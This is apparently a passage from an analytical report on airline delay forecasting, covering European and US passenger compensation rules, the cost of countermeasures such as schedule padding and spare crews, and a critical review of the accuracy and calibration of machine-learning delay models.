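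In Europe, the cost of a delay to the airline can jump at three hours because of compensation law. If a flight of up to 1,500 km with 180 passengers arrives more than three hours late through the airline's fault, the airline owes each passenger 250 euros, or 45,000 euros in total. According to BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, 38% of eligible passengers exercise their rights, which would reduce the expected bill to about 17,100 euros.

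Because of these steps, saving 15 minutes may be worth very little on a flight that would otherwise be an hour late, but tens of thousands of euros on one that would otherwise be three hours and ten minutes late. The airline therefore needs a forecast of the probability that the delay will pass a particular step, and the relevant step differs from flight to flight.

### Compensation and refund rules in late 2026

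The European Union has just revised its compensation law, Regulation 261/2004, but kept the three-hour delay threshold and the main amounts. European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) gives these as 250 euros for journeys up to 1,500 km, 400 euros for longer journeys within the EU and other journeys up to 3,500 km, and 600 euros for all others. The airline can halve the 600-euro payment if the delay is no more than four hours, so its cost can jump again beyond that. Governments had wanted to raise the threshold and cut the payouts, and Kiorri and Yilmaz's *Air passengers' rights* (2026) describes stopping them as Parliament's main achievement.

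The revision entered into force on 22 October 2026 but applies only from 23 October 2027, according to *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide from SkyRefund, a company that handles compensation claims. *Was sich 2027 bei Fluggastrechten in der EU ändert* (2026), a German news report, also gives the 2027 date.

The new claims procedure is the change most likely to raise airlines' costs. Within four days of the journey, airlines will have to send passengers instructions for claiming. They will then have 30 days from a claim to pay it or justify a refusal. If more passengers claim, preventing a long delay will save airlines more money. SkyRefund, which has a commercial interest, objects that an airline need not send the instructions if it considers the delay exempt. Another change will let passengers whose flight is cancelled arrange their own new route if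 the airline does not offer one within three hours, and claim back up to four times the ticket price.

Airlines owe no compensation for disruption caused by "extraordinary circumstances", such as bad weather or an air traffic control strike. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) also requires them to prove that they could not have avoided the disruption by taking all reasonable measures. This might be harder to prove for an airline that ignored an accurate forecast.

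The same text limits what an airline can gain by rescheduling a flight after a forecast. If the airline moves the flight later less than 14 days before departure, the delay still counts from the original arrival time. Rescheduling can therefore avoid compensation only if the airline does it at least two weeks ahead, when delay forecasts have little information to draw on.

US law entitles passengers to refunds for long delays but not to cash compensation. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Rule on Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024), passengers can get a refund when a domestic flight is delayed by at least three hours or an international flight by at least six, but only if they decide not to travel. The Biden administration had proposed payments of $200 to $300 for domestic delays of at least three hours, and up to $775 for delays of at least nine. The Trump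 administration withdrew that plan in November 2025, as reported in CBS News' *White House drops plan to make airlines pay travelers for delayed flights*. Airlines had opposed such rules. Airlines for America's *Summary Report for A4A Pax Protection Analysis* (2024) argues that the European and Canadian systems are costly because airlines must pay cash for long delays and look after passengers even when they are not at fault.

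US airlines promise meals and hotels when a delay is within their control, but fewer delays will soon be classed that way. Marketplace's *If your next flight gets delayed or canceled, compensation could look different* (2026) lists ten kinds of event that the government will no longer attribute to the airline, including medical emergencies, some cyberattacks and unscheduled maintenance that cannot wait. Baskas (2026), in *10 Types of Flight Delays*, gives the starting date as 1 February 2027. Official statistics on the causes of delays before and after the change will not be comparable, because the share classed as within airlines' control will fall even if the actual causes stay the same. *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, reports that the Department of Transportation is also working on a narrower definition of the cancellations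 that entitle passengers to refunds.

### The price of each countermeasure

**Schedule padding** means adding minutes to the timetable. An extra scheduled minute burns no fuel, but the airline pays the crew for it and gets less use out of the aircraft. In the US accounts, those two items come to about $45 a minute, or about $450 per flight for ten minutes of padding. US scheduled and actual flight times were nearly identical until 2000 and then diverged, according to Aviación al Día's *Airline Delays in U.S. Have Quadrupled in 30 Years, Harvard Researcher Says* (2025). The researcher, Maxwell Tabarrok, estimated that this costs passengers about $6 billion a year, valuing their time at the average US wage. Some of that time is not lost, since people who land early can leave the airport early.

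An airline pays the ownership cost of a spare aircraft even when it stays parked. At $10.19 a minute and ten hours of normal flying a day, that is about $6,100 a day. A standby crew that would otherwise fly for five hours costs about $10,600. The airline has to buy or lease the aircraft long in advance, so a forecast issued the evening before can affect only the crew decision.

**Extra fuel** is cheap to carry because the airline keeps what it does not burn. As a rule of thumb, carrying it burns about 3% of its weight per hour of flight. Fuel for 30 more minutes is worth about $1,000 at the average US rate, so carrying it costs about $60 on a two-hour flight and $240 on an eight-hour one.

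**Flying faster** can recover a few minutes. If a two-hour flight burns 3% more fuel to arrive three minutes earlier, the extra fuel costs about $120, or $40 a minute. That is worth paying if it saves twenty connections, but not if the passengers then wait for a gate. *The challenge of managing airline delay costs* (Cook and Tanner, 2009) compares the cost of delays of different lengths with fuel and future emissions charges, both before departure and in flight. A companion paper, *Dynamic cost indexing* (Cook, Tanner and colleagues, 2009), describes a tool that does this for individual flights. It notes that many airlines struggle to work out what their time costs, which would also make delay forecasts harder to use.

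**Holding a connecting flight** delays everyone already on it. Suppose an airline holds 150 passengers at the gate for 15 minutes so that ten others can make the flight. The hold costs the airline up to $1,000 and the waiting passengers about $1,800 in time. If the ten would otherwise wait four hours for the next flight, the hold saves them about $1,900, which is not enough to justify it. If they would otherwise wait 12 hours because it is the last flight of the day, the hold saves them $5,600 and the airline also avoids paying for ten hotel rooms. These figures leave out any connections that the held passengers then miss.

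**Cancelling early** saves the flight's fuel and maintenance costs, about $6,200 for a two-hour trip. Most of the crew and ownership costs remain, and the airline loses the fares of passengers who take a refund. If 60 passengers each take a $150 refund, it loses $9,000, so cancelling pays only if it prevents larger losses on later flights. In Europe, the airline may also owe compensation if it cancels less than 14 days ahead, unless it offers a replacement close to the original times. It owes no compensation there for a two-hour delay, so an airline that expects one has good reason to run the flight late.

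Holding an aircraft on the ground costs between $49 and $68 a minute, depending on whether maintenance costs rise while it is parked. Holding it in the air costs about $101 a minute, and most of the difference is fuel. Circling also uses up fuel reserves and can end in a diversion.

### Padding every flight or acting on a few

An airline pays for padding on every flight, but a forecast lets it pay only for the flights that the model flags. In the two-group model described earlier, 20 out of 100 flights are late. The model flags 25 flights, and 15 of those are late.

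Ten minutes of padding on all 100 flights costs about $45,400, or $2,270 for each late flight that it helps. Acting on the 25 flagged flights helps only 15 late ones. At the same cost per late flight, the airline could spend up to $1,360 on each flagged flight, three times the $454 cost of padding one flight. It could spend three times as much because flagged flights are late three times as often as the average flight (60% against 20%). With the weaker model, whose flagged flights had a 40% chance of delay, it could spend only twice as much.

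Forecasting is clearly better than padding for long delays. The invented evening flight has only a one-in-twenty chance of a delay above 70 minutes, but padding it by 70 minutes would cost nearly $3,200 every day. Padding is better suited to delays of a few minutes, which are frequent and hard to predict. It also helps the five late flights that the model misses, and it does not depend on finding a free crew or aircraft on the day. An airline will usually want both, and a better forecast would let it trim the padding only if it had a countermeasure ready to use instead.

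### Three break-even probabilities

The following table applies the break-even rule to three decisions. It considers only the airline's costs and assumes that the countermeasure always works.

| Decision | Cost of acting | Loss it prevents | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load 30 minutes of extra fuel for a two-hour flight | $60 | $6,000 | 1% |
| Put a crew on standby for a spare aircraft in Europe | $10,600 | $19,700 to $51,800 | 20% to 54% |
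| Hold a flight at the gate so that it need not circle | $49 to $68 per minute | $101 per minute | 49% to 67% |

The probability in each row is for a different event. For **fuel**, it is the chance that the flight would have to divert without the extra 30 minutes. The loss includes an extra hour of flying and taxiing but not landing fees or the passengers' time, so the true break-even is probably below 1%. On an eight-hour flight, the same diversion cost gives a break-even of 4%. Both figures fit the range of 1% to 12% that Richardson cites for extra fuel. With a break-even this low, a forecast of "probably no delay" is no reason for the dispatcher to leave the fuel behind.

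For the **standby crew**, the relevant probability is the chance that at least one flight from the base would be more than three hours late for a reason that requires compensation. The loss is 250 euros for each of 180 passengers, at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. The low figure for the loss assumes that 38% of them claim, and the high figure assumes that all do. Suppose the base has 50 flights, each with an independent 1% risk. The chance of at least one such delay is then 39%. If 38% of passengers claim, the break-even probability is 54% and the airline should not pay for the crew. If the new EU procedure raised the share to 60%, the break-even would fall to 34% and the airline should pay for the crew, even though the forecast is the same. A storm might raise the risk of long delays without making the crew more valuable, because the airline may owe no compensation for delays caused by weather.

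For **holding at the gate**, the relevant probability is the chance that the destination will be too busy to accept the flight on time. The break-even probability depends mainly on whose costs are counted. If the airline's contracts pay crews nothing extra for waiting at the gate and maintenance costs do not rise, the ground cost falls to $14 a minute and the break-even to 14%. If the calculation includes the time of 150 passengers, the original range rises to between 76% and 85%, because an unnecessary hold delays all of them. An airline and an air traffic manager could therefore agree that a 50% forecast is well calibrated and still disagree about whether to hold the flight.

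## How accurate the models are on past flights

A break-even probability is useful only to someone who can tell which flights have a higher probability of delay. Researchers test whether a model can do this by comparing its forecasts for past flights with the actual delays. They also compare the model with a baseline, a simple forecast that it must beat to be worth using. The baseline is often "on time" for every flight, which was right for 80% of flights in the earlier example.

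### Several days ahead

The Geneva study by Dalmau and colleagues is one of the more careful tests, because it compares the model with two baselines and evaluates it only on flights later than those it learned from. It covers about 170,000 departures and as many arrivals between October 2018 and December 2022. One baseline assumes that every flight is exactly on time. The other, which anyone could compile in a spreadsheet, groups past flights by season, time of day and the airport at the other end of the route, and uses the quantiles of each group's delays as the forecast for new flights in that group.

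The table gives the average pinball error for departures, in minutes. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Quantile | Every flight on time | Historical statistics | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 13.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| 95% | 17.4 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Sum | 48.1 | 32.2 | 28.0 |

Historical statistics, without any machine learning, accounted for 15.9 minutes of the 20.1-minute fall in summed error. The pattern for arrivals is similar, with sums of 48.6, 33.6 and 30.3 minutes.

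The sum understates how useful machine learning is, because most of the improvement from the statistics is at the 95% quantile, where the on-time baseline is absurd. It implies that 95% of flights will not be even a minute late. The median gives a fairer comparison. Pinball error at the median is half the mean absolute error (the average gap between the forecast and the actual delay), so the mean absolute error for departures was about 19.2 minutes for the on-time baseline, 17.8 for the statistics and 15.8 for the model. Machine learning therefore contributed more than half of the improvement. For arrivals, the statistics did no better than the on-time baseline, and the model reduced the error from about 19.4 to 17.6 minutes.

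As described earlier, pinball errors can be converted into money. For an airline that loses 190 euros for each minute it is short and 10 for each minute it leaves unused, the cost is 200 times the pinball error at the 95% quantile. Planning with the historical statistics instead of assuming the flight will be on time would save this airline 2,220 euros per flight, and using the model instead of the statistics would save another 220. For an airline with costs of 30 and 10 euros, the statistics would save 144 euros per flight and the model another 64. An airline can make these savings only if it can still adjust its plans for individual flights a few days ahead.

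No single input dominated the Geneva forecasts. The expected number of passengers had the most influence on the 5% quantile for departures, and flights with more passengers tended to leave later. The hour, month and airline had the most influence on the 95% quantile, so the hour and month are more useful for predicting very long delays than ordinary ones. Heavy traffic in the same hour raised the forecasts only slightly.

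The test was also hard because it included the summer of 2022, when the average delay in Europe reached 23 minutes per flight, the highest in five years. Results from a calmer year could be quite different. Even so, an average error of about 16 minutes is more than the 15-minute margin that separates an on-time flight from a late one. The model can identify hours and groups of flights with a high risk of delay days ahead, but it is little help in predicting any particular flight.

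### One or two days ahead

Lemay and Bastin forecast punctuality at a large airport up to 36 hours ahead, using weather forecasts and other inputs. Of their 16,633 test departures, 64% were on time. Their most accurate model correctly classified 72% of all test departures as late or on time. It predicted that about a quarter of the flights would be late, and 66% of those were, compared with 26% of the rest.

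Their random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, was right only 70% of the time but caught more of the late flights. Only 22% of the flights it left unflagged were late. An airline with a break-even of 25% would prefer this less accurate model. With the more accurate one it should protect even the unflagged flights, since 26% of them are late, so the forecast would not change any of its decisions. (Both models might do better for this airline with a different cut-off.)

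The most influential inputs were the past delay rates of the flight number and the airline. Both are simple historical statistics, so a table of past delay rates by flight number would have been a natural baseline, but the study does not include one. The test was also easier than Geneva's, because Lemay and Bastin split their flights at random instead of by date.

One model predicted departure delays with a mean absolute error of 20.1 minutes, compared with 25.1 for a linear regression. Part of the gap arises because the model was trained to predict the median delay, which gives the smallest mean absolute error, whereas ordinary linear regression predicts the average. On root mean square error, which favours forecasts of the average, the two were closer, at 53.5 and 56.7 minutes.

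An airline planning the next day also wants to know which flights air traffic flow management (ATFM) will restrict. Researchers at the University of Westminster and the Technical University of Catalonia built models to predict this, using data on about 200,000 flights by one European airline in 2018 (Mas-Pujol and Delgado, 2024, *Prediction of ATFM impact for individual flights*). Three of the models make yes-or-no predictions a day ahead. The table compares each with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome.

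| Question | Accuracy of the more common answer | Accuracy of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the flight face a flow restriction? | 67% ("no") | 82% |
| If so, is the restriction in the airspace or at an airport? | 61% ("airspace") | 87% |
| If so, will the delay be zero? | 69% ("no") | 68% |

A restricted flight can have zero delay if its take-off slot matches its planned departure time. The airline still needs to know about the slot because it lasts only 15 minutes. If the inbound aircraft is late and the flight misses it, the next slot may be much later.

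The baselines are based on the full dataset, in which about a third of flights were restricted, but the published error rates are possible only if about half of the test flights were. Mas-Pujol and Delgado do not mention balancing the test set. If they did balance it, the model's accuracy at the real share would still be about 82%, but only about 70% of the flights it flagged would face a restriction, not 82%. About 10% of the unflagged flights would face one, so the model would still separate the two groups well enough to be useful for planning the next day.

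The zero-delay model also gives some information about which flights will have no delay, even though always answering "no" is slightly more accurate. At the real share of zero-delay flights, about 49% of the flights it marks as zero-delay would have no delay, compared with 18% of the others.

A fourth model predicts how long the delay will be for restricted flights that are delayed, with a mean absolute error of 9.6 minutes. This may be no better than guessing the same delay for every flight. Two thirds of these delays were between 5 and 20 minutes, about a fifth were shorter and about a seventh were longer. If the delays were spread evenly within the two shorter bands, always guessing 12.5 minutes would give a smaller error, unless the delays above 20 minutes averaged more than about 48 minutes.

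### When the inbound aircraft is known

Forecast accuracy improves most on the day of the flight, when a forecaster can follow the aircraft through its earlier flights. Shelke, Shelke and colleagues (*FlightSense*, 2026) measured this improvement on 7.07 million US flights from 2018. They trained three versions of a boosted-tree model to predict whether a flight would arrive at least 15 minutes late, and tested all three on the same 707,147 flights.

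The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen late flight than to a randomly chosen on-time one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC does not depend on the share of flights that are late, so it is easier to compare between studies than accuracy. But it measures only the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

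| Information used | AUC | Accuracy | Share of flagged flights that were late | Share of late flights caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule | 0.732 | 68.7% | 33% | 64% |
| Schedule and the aircraft's earlier flights | 0.875 | 84.8% | 58% | 71% |
| All of these and weather | 0.879 | 85.3% | 60% | 72% |

Only 19.1% of the flights were late, so forecasting "on time" for every flight would have been right 80.9% of the time. The schedule-only version is far less accurate because Shelke and colleagues gave each late flight about four times the weight of an on-time one in training. This weighting helps the model catch more late flights but also causes many false alarms.

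The model would still be worth using. If the airline in the earlier example, with its break-even of 25%, acted on every flight that the schedule-only version flagged, it would save about 21% of what a perfect forecast would save. A forecast of "always on time" would save it nothing. If the model also used data on the aircraft's earlier flights, the figure would rise to about 54%. This version separates flights with a 58% risk of delay from those with a 7% risk, almost the same split as in the invented two-group model used earlier.

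The jump is largely due to knock-on delay, described earlier, because the schedule does not show whether the inbound aircraft is late. The four most influential inputs in *FlightSense* all concerned the aircraft's earlier flights, so none of them help with the first flight of the day.

The comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because the schedule-only version did not include the departure time. Shelke and colleagues added the hour of departure, along with past delay rates for the route and airline, in the same step as the aircraft's earlier flights. The hour and the delay rates are known at booking, and the Geneva study found the hour to be one of the best guides to long delays. Other choices make all three versions look better than they would be in use. Shelke and colleagues split the flights randomly into training and test sets, and one input was the flight's actual time in the air,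 which is known only after landing.

The model uses the actual arrival delay of the inbound flight, so it cannot produce a forecast until that aircraft has arrived. Excluding first flights of the day, 27% of the flights had less than 45 minutes scheduled on the ground. For these, the forecast would come less than 45 minutes before departure, and later still if the inbound flight was late. That is too late to call in a standby crew and probably too late to swap aircraft. A live system could use the inbound flight's estimated arrival instead, which would give more time but make the forecast less accurate.

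Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction*, tried to make better use of the same kind of information with two models. The first estimates the chance that the airline will make up at least as much of an inbound delay on the ground as it usually does at that airport. The second uses this estimate, along with the schedule, weather and congestion, to predict whether the flight will leave more than 15 minutes late.

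Zhou used US domestic flights from the summer of 2023, of which 77.2% left on time. A standard boosted-tree model classified 86.9% of flights correctly, with an AUC of 0.865. A two-step version, which includes an estimate of recovered time, reached 89.2% and 0.898. The paper's abstract describes the 89.2% as precision in identifying delayed flights, but the results report it as overall accuracy. At the cut-off that gave this accuracy, 82% of the flagged flights were late, and the model caught 67% of all late flights. The estimate of recovered time comes largely from inputs that a single model could also use, so the gain must come mostly from handling that information better.

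The study also found that, at the major airports examined, inbound delays of less than 15 minutes tended to grow before the next departure, while airlines usually recovered part of a longer delay. At Seattle, Chicago O'Hare and Dallas/Fort Worth, they recovered more than 20 minutes when the inbound flight was over 90 minutes late. Assuming that a delay carries over in full would therefore tend to underestimate the next departure's delay when the inbound delay is short and overestimate it when the inbound delay is long.

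Neither Zhou nor Shelke and colleagues compare their models with the obvious baseline, the inbound aircraft's arrival time plus the minimum time on the ground, which airlines can already calculate for every flight. A model that beats "always on time" by 12 percentage points might beat the airline's own estimate by much less. It is more informative to compare a model with the forecasts its users already have. EUROCONTROL did this in 2021, when it compared a machine-learning model of take-off times with its operational system.

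### After the aircraft has left

Some of the highest accuracies in the field are for forecasts made after departure. In *Queue Up for Takeoff*, Aghanya, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat an aircraft's day as a queue, with each flight waiting for the previous one to finish. They estimate the backlog from each flight's distance and time in the air, and a neural network gives more weight to flights with a large backlog. The network uses three consecutive flights by the same aircraft to place the third one's arrival delay in one of five bands, from "at most 15 minutes" to "more than four hours".

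Aghanya and colleagues trained the network on US flights from four months of 2022 and tested it on European flights without retraining. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.5%. Three other types of model, also trained on US flights, scored between 59.6% and 81.1% on the European flights. This is some evidence that patterns of knock-on delay carry over from one continent to another. But the results do not include the share of flights in the largest band, so we cannot tell how far 83.5% is above the baseline.

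The inputs include the flight's own departure delay, which largely determines its arrival delay. The forecast might help someone waiting at the destination, but it comes too late for decisions made before departure. The network's best US result, 92.7%, also relies on the recorded minutes of weather delay. Shelke and colleagues exclude that record from their model because it does not exist until the flight is over.

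*LLM4Delay* (Phisannupawong, Damanik and Choi, 2025) makes its forecast even later, after an aircraft has entered the busy airspace around Seoul's Incheon airport. A small language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, processes flight details, weather reports and official notices. A separate network condenses the tracks of the arriving aircraft and others nearby into a form the language model can use alongside the text. The system then predicts how many minutes the aircraft will take to get from entering this airspace to reaching the gate.

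Phisannupawong and colleagues' system had a mean absolute error of 1.13 minutes on the most recent tenth of each month's flights. A conventional neural network that was also given the aircraft's track had an error of 1.40 minutes, and a boosted-tree model that was not given the track had an error of 2.80. Phisannupawong and colleagues also retrained their system without some of its inputs. Removing all the text raised the error to 1.17 minutes, while removing all the tracks raised it to 3.33. The system therefore gets nearly all its accuracy from the positions of aircraft.

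The error of about one minute is not comparable with the 16 minutes at Geneva, because the forecast covers only the last part of the journey. By the time an aircraft reaches the airspace around its destination, almost all of its delay has already happened and the forecaster knows it exactly. The forecast could help an airport to time its gate and ground crews.

### What weather forecasts have added

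AI weather models such as *GenCast* have improved rapidly, but none of these delay studies reports using one. Their potential to improve delay forecasts therefore has to be judged from tests with ordinary weather data, which have had mixed results.

Mas-Pujol and Delgado's model was right about flow restrictions 71% of the time when it used only fixed information, such as the hour and the size of the airports. Adding weather forecasts and expected traffic raised this to 82%. A related model that used the actual weather and the final flight plans reached 88%. Perfect knowledge of the weather and flight plans would therefore add about six percentage points, and a better weather forecast could provide only part of that.

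Predictions of where the restriction would be were worse when based on the actual weather and flight plans (84%) than on forecasts (87%). Mas-Pujol and Delgado suggest that this is because air traffic managers rely on forecasts when they set restrictions. If managers restrict traffic for a storm that never arrives, a delay model given the correct weather will miss the restriction. Better weather forecasts would therefore improve delay predictions most if managers used them too.

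In *FlightSense*, adding weather raised the AUC by only about 0.003. This is weak evidence about the value of weather forecasts, because the weather data were crude. The data covered only ten departure airports, and flights from every other airport were given a typical value. They were also daily totals and averages, so a morning flight and an evening flight had the same weather even if a storm hit at 17:00. In addition, the aircraft's earlier delays already reflected part of the weather's effect.

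Annual averages don't show how much weather matters on bad days. Zhou compares two days in Atlanta in August 2023. On 6 August, when heavy rain fell in the afternoon, the average departure delay was 61.6 minutes, and inbound delays of every length grew longer before the next departure. On 22 August, in clear weather, the average was 1.3 minutes, and airlines made up between 2 and 25 minutes of inbound delays. Because days like 6 August are rare, predicting them much better would hardly change a model's annual accuracy. But airlines need forecasts most on those days, so researchers should report results for stormy days separately.

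### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

The accuracies in these studies range from 68% to 93%, but they are not comparable enough to rank the models. The models forecast different events, such as late departures, late arrivals and flow restrictions, at airports and in seasons with different shares of late flights. Some use information available at booking, while others use information that exists only after take-off. Some tests are easier because they split flights randomly between training and test data. Accuracy also depends on how much weight the researcher gives to late flights, even when the model ranks flights by delay risk equally well.

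The table includes only results with a known baseline, starting with the forecasts that could be made earliest. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the model removed.

| Forecast | Earliest moment | Baseline accuracy | Model accuracy | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late arrival, schedule only (Shelke and colleagues) | At booking | 81% | 69% | None |
| Late departure from one airport (Lemay and Bastin) | 36 hours ahead | 64% | 72% | 22% |
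| Flow restriction (Mas-Pujol and Delgado) | The day before | 67% | 82% | 45% |
| Late arrival, with earlier flights (Shelke and colleagues) | When the inbound aircraft arrives | 81% | 85% | 20% |
| Late departure, standard model (Zhou) | When the inbound aircraft arrives | 77% | 87% | 42% |
| Late departure, two-step model (Zhou) | When the inbound aircraft arrives | 77% | 89% | 53% |

Even the last column is only a rough guide. Zhou's standard model removed twice the share of errors that the *FlightSense* version with earlier flights did, yet their AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.865 and 0.875. The two models rank flights about equally well, so much of the difference in errors removed probably comes from how readily each flags a flight as late. The most reliable comparisons are within a single study, where the flights and the method stay the same and only the information given to the model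 changes.

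## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

A high AUC shows that a model ranks flights well by risk of delay, but an airline that compares a forecast with its break-even probability also needs the stated probability to be accurate. Its accuracy depends on how researchers build the model and which flights they train it on.

### KLM's departure forecast

A dispatcher issues the final flight plan, including the fuel load, about 90 minutes before departure. A flight that leaves late can fly faster to protect its passengers' connections, but only with extra fuel on board. Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built a delay forecast for this fuel decision in *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights*, a joint study by Delft University of Technology and the Dutch airline KLM. The flight may lack the fuel to catch up if the forecast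 is too low, or carry unnecessary weight if it is too high. Delays of 5 to 25 minutes matter most, because a crew can recover only so much time in the air.

The model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, trained on flights from the airline's hub between January 2020 and August 2023. Its 15 inputs include the inbound aircraft's delay, the latest start-up time from air traffic control and recent delays at the airport. Beltman and colleagues averaged the trees' predictions and also treated the spread of those predictions as a probability distribution. For comparison, they trained two versions of the boosted-tree program CatBoost 1,000 times each.

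| Model, 90 minutes ahead | Mean absolute error | Width of the middle half of predictions | Flights inside the predicted range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 8.46 min | 5.3 min | 76% |
| CatBoost, few large steps | 8.26 min | 2.4 min | 42% |
| CatBoost, many small steps | 8.20 min | 0.4 min | 7% |

The model with the smallest error gave by far the worst estimates of uncertainty, and Beltman and colleagues sensibly chose the random forest instead. But they set no target for the share of flights that should fall within the predicted range, so 76% is hard to judge on its own.

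The range runs from the lowest of the 1,000 predictions to the highest. If the distribution were calibrated, the actual delay would behave like one more draw from it. The delay would be equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the order, so it would fall outside the range on about 0.2% of flights (2 in 1,001). With the random forest, 24% of actual delays fell outside the range.

This happens because each tree predicts the average delay of a group of flights. A tree in this forest sorts about 134,000 training flights into at most 1,024 groups, or some 130 flights per group. The spread of the trees' predictions therefore shows how much they disagree about the average, and leaves out most of the variation between individual flights. The middle half of the predictions is too narrow for the same reason. It spans 5 minutes, but with errors as large as the forest's, it should span something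 like 12 to 16. A researcher could fix much of this by pooling the individual delays in each group instead of their averages. As it stands, a dispatcher should not read "90% of the trees are below 20 minutes" as a 90% chance of a delay below 20 minutes.

### The two trial runs

Beltman and colleagues also tested the model in two shadow runs at the airline in October 2023, one on European and one on intercontinental flights. In a shadow run, a model makes forecasts for real flights but nobody acts on them. The input data did not arrive in real time, so they could evaluate the forecasts only afterwards.

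The runs covered 15 flights. The mean absolute error 90 minutes ahead was 5.7 minutes, which is better than in the main test. But 12 of the 15 forecasts were too high, and the other three were too low by less than a minute. The average forecast delay was 22.9 minutes, and the average actual delay was 17.5 minutes.

One flight left 32 minutes late because its aircraft came back late from maintenance. The model had no maintenance data, but the start-up time already included the delay, so the model forecast 32.4 minutes. Another flight was carrying an urgent part, so staff hurried the work on the ground and the flight left 14 minutes late instead of the predicted 29. Beltman and colleagues conclude that the runs prove the model is robust in real operations, but 15 flights on two days are too few to show that. They also recommend further runs.

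### Which flights the model learned from

Given how Beltman and colleagues prepared the data, one would expect the forecasts to run too high. They changed the mix of flights in three ways, and each affects the probabilities differently.

The researchers removed flights whose official delay code they classed as unpredictable, such as those with technical faults. This helps a model learn regular patterns, but it makes the predicted chance of delay too low, because future flights can still have these problems. Suppose 5% of flights have an unpredictable problem that makes them late, and the model correctly gives the others a 20% chance of delay. The real chance is then 5% + 95% × 20%, or 24%. An airline can make this correction itself if it counts the flights it removes.

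They also dropped the longest 1% of delays, which left a range from 20 minutes early to 97 minutes late. A random forest only averages delays from its training flights, so this one can never forecast more than 97 minutes. It assigns zero probability to a three-hour delay, where European compensation begins. This limit does no harm in fuel planning, because no crew can make up 97 minutes in the air, but it makes the forecast useless for deciding whether to pay for a standby crew.

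The third change pushes forecasts up. Most flights leave close to schedule, and a model trained on all of them tends to predict small delays for everyone. To counter this, Beltman and colleagues capped the number of flights at each delay value at the number delayed by 15 minutes, and discarded the excess at random.

To see the effect, take 100 similar flights, of which 20 are late. If a researcher discards half of the 80 on-time flights, 20 of the remaining 60 are late, and the model learns a risk of 33% instead of 20%. In general, if the researcher keeps all the late flights and a share $k$ of the others, a stated probability $q$ corresponds to a true probability of

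$$p = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}.$$

With half of the on-time flights discarded ($k = 0.5$), the numbers shift as follows.

| True chance of delay | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated chance | 10% | 18% | 33% | 57% | 75% |

The order of the flights stays the same, so the AUC does not change. But the airline in the earlier examples, with its break-even of 25%, would now act on every flight with a true risk above 14%. Acting on a flight with a true risk of 20% wastes 400 euros on average. Forecasts in minutes rise too. If the 80 on-time flights average 3 minutes late and the 20 late ones average 40, thinning raises the average delay from 10.4 minutes to 15.3.

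The correction is simple if the researcher has recorded how many flights of each kind were discarded. For a yes-or-no forecast, the formula above is enough. For a whole distribution, the researcher divides the stated probability of each delay value by the share of flights with that delay that were kept, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The researcher can instead give each remaining flight a larger weight in training, to stand in for the discarded ones. Beltman and colleagues report no correction of this kind.

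They apparently thinned the test flights as well. The test set of 33,532 flights was a fifth of the data, which implies a total of about 168,000, but 286,000 flights remained after the initial cleaning. If they did thin the test set, the error of 8.46 minutes and the 76% coverage were measured on flights with a far larger share of long delays than the airline really has. The thinning also makes it harder to compare the random forest with the airline's existing model, a moving average of past delays, which had a mean absolute error of 9.51 minutes. The published error statistics imply that actual delays had a standard deviation of about 20 minutes in the existing model's test and 18 in the random forest's, so the two models were probably not tested on the same flights.

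Rebalancing of this kind is common. In *Forecasting of Airline En Route Delay for Individual Flights with Supervised Learning*, Dolman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) predicted how much longer than planned KLM's flights from North America would take. They removed many flights that were within five minutes of plan, and acknowledged that this may improve forecasts for unusual flights but worsen those for ordinary ones. *Predicting Flight Delays Using Machine Learning* instead adds artificial late flights, made by blending the data of similar real ones. It reports an accuracy of 94.7%, which does not show whether its probabilities are right. The *FlightSense* model described earlier gave late flights about four times the normal weight, which has the same effect as discarding three quarters of the on-time ones, so a stated 50% from that model would mean a true risk of about 20%.

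### Checking the probabilities

Beltman and colleagues found that their forecasts were 5.2 minutes too high on average for flights that left up to 15 minutes late, and 9.7 minutes too low for later ones. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would show this pattern, because delays depend partly on luck, and grouping flights by their actual delay puts more of the lucky ones in the first group and more of the unlucky ones in the second. A test of calibration has to group flights by their forecast instead.

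A reliability diagram compares the stated probabilities with how often flights were late. The analyst groups flights by their stated chance of delay, such as 25% to 35%, and plots the share of each group that was actually late against the group's average forecast. If the probabilities are accurate, the points should lie along the diagonal. Points below it mean that the stated probabilities are too high, as they would be after thinning.

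Small groups make the diagram unreliable. If 100 independent flights each have a 30% risk of being late, anywhere from 21 to 39 could easily be late. Flights on the same day share weather and congestion, so 100 flights from three days provide much less evidence than 100 flights spread over a year.

A forecast range of delays or times can likewise be checked by counting how many outcomes fall inside it. Derie (2025) did this in *Dynamically Predicting Airliner's Turnaround Time*, a master's thesis carried out at Swiss International Air Lines. The thesis forecasts the time between an aircraft's arrival at the gate and its next departure, which can be added to the inbound arrival time to give a departure time. Derie trained boosted trees to predict the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on 66,000 turnarounds up to March 2025, then tested them on 12,000 from the following eleven weeks.

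| Part of the forecast | Target | All forecasts | When the inbound flight takes off | When it reaches the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 95% quantile | 90% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
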